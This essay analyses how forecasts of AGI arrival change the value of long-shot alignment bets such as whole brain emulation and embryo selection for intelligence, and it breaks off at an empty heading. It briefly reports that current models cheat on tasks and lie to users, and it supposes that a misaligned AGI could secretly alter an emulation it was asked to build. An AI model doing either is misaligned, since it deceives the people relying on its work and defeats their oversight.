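# How beliefs about AI timelines shape which long-shot alignment bet a pessimist backs

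## What the long-shot bets are and why timing matters to them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems more capable than their makers. The leading companies do this mostly through training. They reward a model for good behaviour, test it, correct the problems they find and start again with the next model. A pessimist about alignment thinks these methods will probably fail on superhuman AI. The best-known pessimist is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the problem around 2003. MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, members of MIRI's governance team, give the reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training sets hundreds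 of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. The hardest problems may appear only when a system is too capable for people to recover from a mistake.

In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally did not think their field was on track. Some have since become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that models pick up human values from the text they train on, and that gradual progress lets researchers fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads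 alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, also values this room for trial and error, but he told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. A pessimist can therefore accept all the progress so far and still doubt that it will carry over to superhuman models.

People who hold this view and still want to act sometimes back a long-shot bet, or moonshot, which is a project with a low chance of success that would greatly improve the outcome if it worked. Whole brain emulation would run a sufficiently detailed model of a particular brain on a computer, giving the world fast digital minds of human origin. Human intelligence amplification would make people substantially more intelligent by biological or technical means, including reprogenetics (choosing or changing a future child's genome). AI-assisted formal verification would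 use AI to help produce computer-checked mathematical proofs that a system meets a stated specification. Deep theory would work out what agency and good decisions are, in terms general enough to hold for minds unlike today's models. Other pessimists first want a halt, an enforced stop to developing more capable AI, and would use the added time to work on one of these projects.

The first two bets share a rationale. MIRI's update reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, think people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment and should leave it to smarter successors. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, those successors would not need to become superintelligent themselves, only smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

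### How a forecast changes the ranking

A project that needs three years to produce results suits a different future from one that needs twenty-five. *Sentient welfare across three futures*, an essay on the prospects of non-human animals, describes any choice of strategy as "an implicit bet on which future" a person will live in. For alignment moonshots, that bet is mainly about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive work. Pessimists fear superintelligence most, but AGI is the more useful deadline, since Scher and colleagues warn that AGI able to automate AI research could set off rapid and uncontrollable gains.

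A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or another named level of AI, arrives. People often use the word for a single year, and the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* why that is misleading. A forecaster who gives a median of four years may also see a real chance of one year or of twenty-five, but almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean between three and five. A bet's lead time is the number of years from now until it could affect the outcome. More money does not always shorten it. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that some work succeeds only after many sequential steps, which nobody can rush at the end.

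The last quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose it is the same every year and call it h. The chance that AGI stays away for one year is 1 − h, for two years (1 − h)², and for L years (1 − h)^L. So a bet with lead time L is ready before AGI with probability (1 − h)^L. If it would work with probability p once ready, its value is

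p × (1 − h)^L

Ord applies this kind of calculation to a book, which he estimates needs about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI, which he defines by its dramatic effects on civilisation, a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. The result is the same if transformative AI has a constant chance of about 4.4% of arriving each year.

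Now take three invented bets. The figures are illustrative and describe no real project.

| Bet | Lead time | Chance of working if ready | Value at h = 5% | Value at h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| B | 10 years | 5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| C | 25 years | 20% | 5.5% | 0.08% |

At a hazard of 5%, C is worth more than three times as much as A, but at 20%, A is worth about thirteen times as much as C. The ranking of the three projects reverses completely, even though the estimates of how hard each one is haven't changed.

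The best choice shifts from C to A over a narrow range of hazards. C is best below about 8.8%, B from there to about 12.3%, and A above that. This means C leads if the median arrival of AGI is more than about seven and a half years away, and A leads if it is less than about five and a third. People who follow AI closely disagree by more than that. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found in February 2026 that the middle half of its 59 respondents gave median dates between 2031 and 2036 for a system able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Different invented numbers would move the crossing points. A slow bet can still be the best choice at a high hazard if its advantage is large enough, and Ord thinks large advantages are common. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with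 it about half the time, after allowing for the chance that AI comes first.

The constant hazard rate is assumed for convenience. Ord once suggested it as the default model of how AI agents fail at longer tasks, because it is the simplest and fit the data reasonably well, but he has since credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton with providing evidence against it. There is also an argument against a constant rate for the arrival of AGI. Carl Shulman thinks the yearly chance is unusually high now because developers are increasing the inputs to AI so quickly, and that it should drop if they reach the limits of that growth without AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes this reasoning and disputes it, on the grounds that it holds only if developers are scaling up everything AGI needs, and that original thinking about intelligence is growing only a little.

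How the hazard changes over time can matter as much as the median. Suppose the hazard is 20% for three years and 5% after that. The median arrival is about three and a half years away, close to the three years implied by a constant 20%. Yet C again ranks first, at 3.3%, against 1.8% for B and 1.0% for A. Two people can agree that AGI will probably come before 2031 and have good reason to back opposite bets, because nearly all the value of a 25-year project comes from worlds where the near-term forecast is wrong.

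The simple model can also fail in ways that adjusting h can't fix. A halt can change the arrival date itself, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last decades. AI can also shorten the lead time. Nesov (2025) argues this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* about theory that people would need decades to make practical without AI. And some bets depend on the order of events rather than the date. Formal verification, for example, may need AI that is capable enough to help to arrive before AI that nobody can control.

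The value of joining a project also differs from the value of the project itself. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) values extra work by multiplying the probability of a scenario by the chance that one more unit of work solves the safety problem in that scenario. Extra work counts for more where there will be little other work, which favours early deadlines. Using median guesses from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the paper found work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50, even though the colleagues thought the early arrival only about a fifth as likely. A second model assumes that work done today attracts more workers later, and under that model work aimed at the later period was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier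 one. The guesses were few and varied widely, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

A bet's chance of success, p, can also shift with the arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that a later arrival gives people longer to build up money, researchers and understanding before the critical period. Two backers who quote the same p may therefore be assuming arrival in different decades.

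### Telling a crux from a correlation

*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as another belief that would greatly change the first if one changed one's mind about it. One can test whether dates are a crux for someone's choice of bet by telling them the arrival date and asking whether they would switch. If a supporter of brain emulation would move to a three-year project on hearing "2029", the date is a crux. Otherwise, they have some other reason for their choice.

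One such reason, common among pessimists, is the belief that no quick approach can work. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that a person who believes this should back slow approaches whatever the timeline, because the quick work would achieve nothing. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion by asking which worlds a pessimist could still save. Someone who is nearly sure of disaster may expect AGI to come late in most of the survivable worlds, and can reasonably aim at those worlds while thinking them unlikely. In the example of the three invented bets, if the chance of working falls to 0.1% for both A and B and stays at 20% for C, then C ranks first even at a hazard of 20%. This pessimist and a supporter of A disagree about how likely A is to work.

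Asking what someone would do if they knew the date of AGI is a harsh test, though. A 25-year project can't finish in time if AGI arrives in 2029, so almost anyone who knew that and had a usable alternative would abandon C. Real news only changes the odds, so it makes sense to ask again with a different hazard rate, say 20% a year where the person had assumed 5%, and see whether the answer holds.

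A researcher's belief about how long an alignment idea takes to put into practice can determine whether timelines matter. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) estimated that engineers could put the best available idea into practice within about 18 months, and concluded that longer forecasts should rarely affect what researchers do. When a reader asked whether he would care about timelines if the job took five years, he replied that he would, to the extent that AGI might arrive on that scale. The difference between 10 and 100 years would then matter a little to him, but the difference between 30 and 100 mostly still would not.

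Timelines can also correlate with the choice of bet without determining it. Another reader of the same post remarked that people who expect AGI within ten years tend to expect it to resemble current models, which affects what research looks useful. johnswentworth agreed that the two are linked but argued that the kind of system that arrives first influences the date. On his account, a researcher who studies current models because AGI will resemble them should continue after hearing a later date, provided the resemblance still holds. Adam Jermyn countered that the date can also influence the kind of system. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would come much later, and researchers would have time to invent other kinds of system.

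The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has the same ambiguity. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more spending against takeover by misaligned AI, and those with later dates leaned towards less. People with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Expecting AGI sooner might make people more worried, or a belief that AI progress is fast and hard to control might equally produce both answers. The organisers asked about dates and priorities separately, so the results don't show whether anyone would change their priorities if their expected date changed.

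Asking only when AGI will arrive can miss a crux that has two parts. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a case where neither of two propositions would change a person's mind by itself. For example, a supporter of brain emulation who learned that AGI is near might carry on because a halt could still buy time. If they learned instead that no halt will come, they might carry on because AGI could still be far off. They might stop only if they learned both.

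## Whole brain emulation, which needs decades or help from AGI

A pessimist who doubts that anyone can train a superhuman AI to share human values may prefer to start from a mind that already has them. An emulated researcher would begin with a real person's values and skills, and people could copy the program and perhaps run it faster than a living brain. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how scientists might build an emulation, an idea that was then still largely theoretical. Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman on the strategy in an early talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She thought emulation might help people build safe AI, though she did not regard it as a stable end state. For that, emulations have to arrive before AGI, or at least before AGI that nobody can control.

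In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads (emulations of particular people) before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the host, jacobjacob, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* The host summarized that a good future seems to require either slower AI progress or more productive alignment researchers, and that uploading offers a third way by running the researchers faster.

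Speed alone would not satisfy every pessimist. One commenter on the dialogue guessed that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would choose an answer that sounded right, and everyone would die as a result. The commenter expected uploading to allow upgrades too, and had more hope for those. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter successors to do the work. A pessimist who agrees with them needs emulations that can learn and change, which are much harder to build than a program that responds like a person for a few seconds.

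### Scanning a brain

An emulation needs a record of one brain's state and rules for how that state changes. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026) treats these as largely separate tasks. djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the memo's rough estimates, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

The first task is to map which of the brain's 86 billion neurons connect to which others, and how strongly, across some 170 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons). This requires images that show details about 15 nanometres across. Electron microscopes can do this, but someone first has to cut the brain into 30 to 40 million slices. By djbinder's figures, 20 of the best instruments would need about four years to image a mouse brain, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger.

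Expansion microscopy instead uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original size, which makes the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. The most advanced version images about 1.3 cubic millimetres per instrument per year, so a human brain would take 900,000 instrument-years. Microscopes with optics 56 times faster exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough.

| Method | Source | Work for one human brain | Equipment cost | Main assumption |
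|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | djbinder | 190,000 instrument-years | About $100 billion | Instruments like today's |
| Expansion microscopy | djbinder | 16,000 instrument-years | About $4 billion | The faster optics become sharp enough |
| Expansion microscopy | 2023 dialogue | About 6 million instrument-years | About $120 billion | Much slower microscopes |
| X-rays from a particle accelerator | 2023 dialogue | About 3,000 instrument-years | About $3 billion | A tenfold gain in speed, and shape alone is enough |

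The two estimates for expansion microscopy differ by a factor of nearly 400, mostly because they are based on different microscope speeds. Scanning could therefore cost as much as a large scientific instrument or as much as a space programme, depending on engineering that nobody has done yet.

The cheapest option in the table, X-ray imaging, also depends on the most doubtful assumption, that a neuron's shape predicts the densities of the proteins in its membrane. X-rays and electron microscopes show a neuron's shape but reveal little about its chemistry. In the dialogue, davidad said that these proteins determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, and he put the chance that they would be a blocker at about 70%. Researchers would have to label the proteins in some samples to find out whether shape predicts their densities. Expansion microscopy can label four to six kinds of protein in one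 pass and up to 20 over repeated rounds, but each round adds time and cost. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it recorded the wrong proteins can't scan that brain again. That is why djbinder thinks any sensible project would scan at least one whole mouse brain first.

### Modelling how a brain learns

The second task looks manageable over milliseconds. Decades of experiments support the equations for how signals travel through a neuron, and simplified models reproduce the firing that researchers record, although nobody knows how much detail the model of each neuron needs. But synapses also grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and some appear or vanish over days and weeks. djbinder expects a model without these changes to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not to learn or form memories.

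One argument for leaving the slow changes out is that people react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap at a synapse. Everything else in fast thinking must then be electrical and happen at cell membranes. Commenters on the dialogue objected that this covers three-second reactions, while research takes hours and weeks. One suggested scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the way into the exam and running the copy with frozen connections. Another replied that the copy might well pass, but that the medallist did most of the learning in the months before. A frozen copy of the physicist Ed Witten would know a great deal of string theory but could not write the next groundbreaking paper.

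davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn. They might still be useful if people can split hard problems into pieces small enough for minds that carry nothing over from one piece to the next, but he was very unsure whether that is possible. He also doubted that uploads with realistic learning would save the world, and gave this as part of the reason he was not pursuing the idea. So by late 2023 the person behind the most ambitious plan was not backing it himself, and the reason he gave was about what uploads could do, not when they would arrive.

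The slow rules are hard to discover because the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so scientists can't watch the same synapses in an intact brain for days, which would be ideal. The most direct alternative is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to measure their molecular state. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what the task requires.

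Small mistakes in the learning rules could undermine the reason for wanting an emulation. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and lack of sleep badly disrupts memory. According to djbinder, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a different personality. A pessimist who chose emulation because it starts with human values would then have to check whether it still had them.

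### How far the field has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews developments since the 2008 roadmap. Following Sandberg and Bostrom, it defines an emulation as something that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. The report's companion site, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the minimum requirements for an emulation, which include nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map and activity on the timescale of neural firing, but not learning.

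Max Schons, who led the project, sets a stricter standard in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He lists changes in wiring among the features any viable emulation must include, and finds that no existing model has all of them. The table combines figures from his essay and the companion site.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | Basic movement in a simulated body |
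| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with corrections under way | Basic whole-brain models |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Simplified neurons with guessed connections, at 1/120 of real speed |

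The cost of wiring maps has fallen about 165-fold, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so in rodents, checking the computer's tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a whole map to cost $1 billion, the full price has to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Starting from $1,000, that is a 100-fold fall for a mouse and a 100,000-fold fall for a human.

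AI is already reducing the work needed to map a mouse brain. Google's neuron-tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts human checking about 80-fold. In 2023, the research charity Wellcome estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million. Estimates of this bet's lead time from 2023 are therefore probably too long, at least for the steps that software can do.

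The larger bottleneck is data on what the neurons do. To set a model's parameters, researchers need recordings of living neurons, ideally from the same animal whose wiring they later map. The record for the worm is about half its neurons for a few minutes. Optical methods can now record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. At the rates Schons gives, a whole mouse brain would need about 700 times as much data per second, and a human brain about 860,000 times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from larger brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. If so, modellers would have to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, a problem that is still unsolved.

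Critics of emulation point out that the worm's wiring has been public since 1986 and that nobody has a faithful emulation of it. Schons answers that worms are unusually hard to record, because they twist and swing their heads in ways that no current algorithm can follow. That is a fair point about the recordings, but it doesn't explain why the models don't learn. According to djbinder, BAAIWorm, the most advanced model of a whole organism in 2026, reproduces the worm's basic movements with connections that don't change.

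### Reaching emulation before AGI

Schons expects that researchers could build an accurate emulation of a small animal such as a fruit fly within three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation would come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would also probably be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, rather than the copy of a trusted researcher that a pessimist wants.

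Under the constant-hazard model, a project that finishes in 2048 has a 32% chance of being ready before AGI if the yearly hazard is 5%, and a 0.7% chance if it is 20%. At the 5% hazard, a 20-year delay lowers the chance to 12%, and a 50-year delay lowers it to 2.5%. Finishing in 2040, the date davidad gave, would raise the chances to 49% at the 5% hazard and 4% at the 20% hazard. But his date was conditional on unlimited funding, and the host of the dialogue remarked that 15 years and about $500 billion was not an easy sell. Most of the surveyed AI safety leaders gave median dates earlier than 2040.

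djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and concludes that emulation is very unlikely to come first. The conclusion follows from the forecast, and someone who gives a 30% chance to AGI arriving after 2050 shouldn't accept it so readily. djbinder also concedes that funding on the scale of AI investment, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it in time. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and such a small field can't absorb a billion dollars quickly.

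AI that falls short of AGI might shorten the schedule too. Participants in the dialogue thought AI could speed up image processing first, then the modelling of neural activity, then microscopy. They put building and maintaining a huge fleet of microscopes last, because they thought automating it would take something close to superintelligence. Schons doubts that gains on individual steps will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent stages, many of them limited by chemistry. He took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but AI is developing so fast that he is now less certain emulation would help with that. He now gives more weight to emulation's value for science and medicine.

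### Reaching emulation after AGI

djbinder thinks a human emulation would still take about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow. Superintelligent AI could easily trace neurons and design experiments, but it could not make living cells mature faster. djbinder's memo allows 3 to 12 months to work out the learning rules, since each batch of neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. It then allows 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and another 2 to 4 to scan a human. The stages mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo's summary gives a delay of "several years", which its detailed estimates support only if the tests fail repeatedly.

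The shorter figures assume a lot of preparation. If a one-year scan needs 16,000 microscopes, a four-month scan needs 48,000 and a two-month scan needs 96,000, and someone has to start building them before the team knows which proteins to look for. A superintelligence might, however, find a quicker way to read a brain. djbinder doubts it, because a scan has to extract petabytes of information (millions of gigabytes) spread through the whole brain, but admits to not having thought about it very hard.

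A year is a long time if AI is improving rapidly. People would also depend on AGI to do the work during that year, and a pessimist expects AGI built by current methods to be untrustworthy. A misaligned system could produce a subtly altered emulation, and people might not notice, because behaviour over months is the hardest thing to check. If people can trust the AGI, they could instead ask it to work on alignment directly. The advocates' best answer is that an emulation can be compared with its original. A participant in the dialogue argued that researchers could test whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as those of the biological system. Nobody can run such a comparison on an AI's proposal for aligning superintelligence. The bet therefore requires about a year in which AI is capable enough to help and people can still control it.

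Money spent now would not shorten that year by much, in djbinder's estimate. An extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. The gain matters only if a halt on more advanced AI is in force and might collapse before the emulation is ready. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and the emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner then raises the chance of being in time by roughly

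h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, that is at most 0.9 percentage points, and djbinder uses 0.3 percentage points as a more realistic figure. In the memo, djbinder then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that politics permits a halt if they are useful, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying these figures together, spending $100 million would reduce existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points.

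Most of these inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the months saved. If early research worked out the learning rules and saved six months, the best-case gain would be about 24 percentage points instead of 0.9. djbinder thinks this unlikely, since almost nobody works on the learning rules and progress may need AI that is close to AGI. The model also counts time only from the arrival of AGI. As an invented example, suppose a halt with an expected length of 25 years began earlier, and emulation took 25 years without AGI's help. Research that saved three of those years would raise the chance of finishing before the halt ended by nearly 5 percentage points. A pessimist who expects a long halt before AGI can therefore use the same formula and reach a much more favourable answer.

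Running an emulation would be expensive. Storing the state of all its synapses would take roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes of memory, and an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. From this, djbinder estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The low end requires deleting most of the weaker synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this. Schons also estimates about 20,000 chips, assuming the simplest possible neurons, though both estimates draw on the same 2025 report. The emulation would run at up to about five times human speed. A team of 100 emulated researchers would need about two million chips, or 5% of djbinder's figure of 40 million for the world's stock at the end of 2026.

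These numbers weaken the hope of a fast and plentiful workforce, at least at first. djbinder estimates that an hour of emulated thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time, and far more than AI. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation could cut the cost, but it is uncertain whether the copy would still think like the original over months. A pessimist may not care much about the comparison with AI, because the point of the bet is to avoid relying on AI for this work, and a halt might leave many chips idle. djbinder also disagrees with the pessimist about trust, arguing that developers can see into language models better than into a human mind and will have tested them far more. The two sides would still disagree about this even if they knew when AGI would arrive.

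### Whether the research could make things worse

Some pessimists think emulation research is itself dangerous. One risk that Thiergart and the host of the dialogue listed is that the path to uploads may also lead to unaligned AGI modelled on the brain. Those who make the fuller form of this objection agree that a complete human emulation would be a great help, but they expect scientists to learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. If scientists discover how the cortex learns, an AI company could build that mechanism into an ordinary model and gain the capability without the human values. Most ambitious projects stall, and an emulation project that stalled after getting most of the way would then have done harm. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would increase the danger, since it is easier to train a component to work well than to make it work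 as a human brain does.

djbinder estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and this would be a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is reassuring about typical research. It says less about a project that comes close to succeeding, because no past work in neuroscience has come near a working emulation, and the objection is about what such a project would reveal. Supporters of brain mapping have a narrower defence. They argue that scientists have already studied the cortex in great detail, so a full wiring map would add little there, while it could reveal how the older parts of the brain produce drives such as compassion, which might help with alignment.

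Thiergart and the host also suggested that short timelines may have made the concern irrelevant. If AGI is a few years away, AI companies will probably reach it with or without ideas from neuroscience. But emulation then has no time to succeed before AGI. The concern is strongest if AGI is decades away or a halt is in place, because a new method taken from the brain could then end the delay that emulation depends on.

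## Genetic intelligence enhancement, in embryos or in adults

Supporters of human intelligence amplification (HIA) hope that smarter people can solve alignment or find a way to avoid building AGI, but they disagree about whom to enhance. Scientists know more about how to select or edit the genomes of embryos, but the children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, though no one knows how to do it. Supporters of both routes share the same view of alignment and want the same result, so the choice between them shows fairly clearly how much the expected date of AGI matters.

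Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI, is the main advocate of the embryo route in this debate. He told Mother Jones (2026) that he had concluded he was not smart enough to solve alignment, and that he doesn't think anybody is today. In late 2024 he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes reprogenetics. He says he changed course because alignment is hard, not because his forecast for AGI changed. In his August 2026 post *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, he responds to people who share his view of alignment but think his project is too late. He also writes that he regrets not starting a decade earlier.

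Smarter people might also build dangerous AI faster. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, expects amplification to lower the risk on balance, but he asks for counterarguments and says he might end up deciding against the work. One of his reasons is that alignment research probably demands more ability than capabilities research. Researchers can measure whether a model has become more capable, but they can't easily tell whether it will keep its goals as it grows smarter. A commenter on the *FAQ* objected that bringing more clever people into the field has so far sped up AI development, and that the world lacks good judgement more than brainpower. Benson-Tilsen thinks it lacks both and that genetics can at least supply the brainpower, a disagreement that knowing when AGI will arrive would not settle.

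### The embryo route, step by step

The starting point is a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from a person's DNA. Many common genetic variants each shift intelligence by a tiny amount. Researchers estimate these shifts by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, then add them up for each embryo:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy.

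Parents can already buy a simple version of the next step by having the embryos from one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) ranked and implanting the one they prefer. One company, Nucleus Genomics, includes intelligence among its predictions. A customer told CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, that she had paid about $10,000, mainly in the hope of a healthy baby. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus trained its latest intelligence score on data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings. The company estimates that choosing the top embryo instead of an average one adds about 7 IQ points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

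The expected gain is the product of two numbers:

gain = m(n) × s

The spread of scores among sibling embryos, s, is about 4.65 IQ points, based on Nucleus's figures. m(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws usually lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, but only 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. Choosing the best of a thousand embryos would therefore add about 15 points. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to be able to have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, 75 points above the population average. Choosing from a single batch of any size won't achieve that unless the parents are already exceptional.

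Even the current gains are disputed. Freedom Bunker reports that the US advertising industry's watchdog found in September 2026 that Nucleus had not shown it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo, and that Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US body for fertility doctors, advised clinics not to use polygenic screening yet.

Larger gains need a supply of eggs and sperm that doesn't depend on surgery. In vitro gametogenesis would make them from ordinary cells, such as blood or skin cells. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes an early-stage attempt to turn blood cells into human eggs by Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Benson-Tilsen considers the lack of a complete and efficient version of this technique one of the field's main technical barriers.

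With that technique, laboratories could select or edit repeatedly before anyone starts a pregnancy. In iterated meiotic selection, they would make egg-like or sperm-like cells, keep those with the best scores, combine them into new stem cells and start again, so one project could cover several generations of breeding. Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the best available copy of each chromosome. Iterated editing would use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the variants directly, a few at a time. Benson-Tilsen is most interested in the two selection methods. The unsolved problems he lists include how to stop genomes from degrading during long periods in cell culture. Laboratories also have to reproduce the chemical marks that control which genes are active in an embryo. Cloning often gets those marks wrong, and many cloned animals have been miscarried or born with severe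 defects.

The law is another obstacle, at least for editing. Mother Jones reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and China all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. Three start-ups had nonetheless shown interest in embryo editing by 2025, according to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Bootstrap Bio, which had spoken openly of raising intelligence, has since closed for lack of funding. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, though one of them has started another company. Preventive, which began in 2025 with $30 million, says it aims to prevent disease.

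The children then have to grow up, for which Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years. A commenter on his post *New cause area* thought 20 to 25 more realistic for someone who has to become an active researcher. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but not the children's growth. One supporter of the embryo route has guessed that there is a 50% chance of a working technique within three to five years. If that is right and the children need 20 years, the first of them could start contributing around 2050. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived by then is 29%. That falls to 8% if the yearly chance is 10%, and to 0.5% if it is 20%. These figures are close to those for emulation on Schons's optimistic schedule.

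### Whether many genetic changes add up

Adding up the effects of genetic variants is valid only if each has roughly the same effect regardless of which others a person carries. A commenter on the *FAQ* called this assumption a grave error. The data come from people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has seen a person who carries nearly all the favourable ones. Combining them might have side effects that take decades to measure.

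Benson-Tilsen's reply is strong for modest changes. He is almost certain that raising IQ by up to 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points, would work for people near the average. Current genetic scores include hundreds of variants and can predict differences between siblings, which is good evidence that the variants themselves matter and not just family circumstances. He also cites genetic data published in 2026 that show no visible departure from simple addition of the variants' effects up to about two standard deviations from the average, equivalent to an IQ of about 130.

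Benson-Tilsen's target is five standard deviations above the average, well beyond the range covered by the evidence he cites. Another commenter, summarizing the same 2026 study, adds that rare variants with large effects dominate at the extremes, where a score built from common variants is less informative. Benson-Tilsen has an argument, which he calls unfinished, that genetic effects keep adding up in this range. One-in-a-million geniuses exist, and if genes explain their ability to the usual extent, then genetic effects have not run out at that level. If genes explain less of it, the effects must stop adding up around two or three standard deviations after showing no sign of this earlier, which he finds odd.

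The argument makes it plausible that human biology allows many more such people, but it is weaker evidence that laboratories could produce them by raising one score. Nucleus's version of the score predicts performance on the verbal and numerical reasoning test of the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Selecting strongly for a test result could also select for unwanted traits. Benson-Tilsen expects such effects to be small, since intelligence mostly has neutral or favourable correlations with the traits researchers have measured. He accepts that pushing any trait too far would eventually damage health.

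### The adult routes

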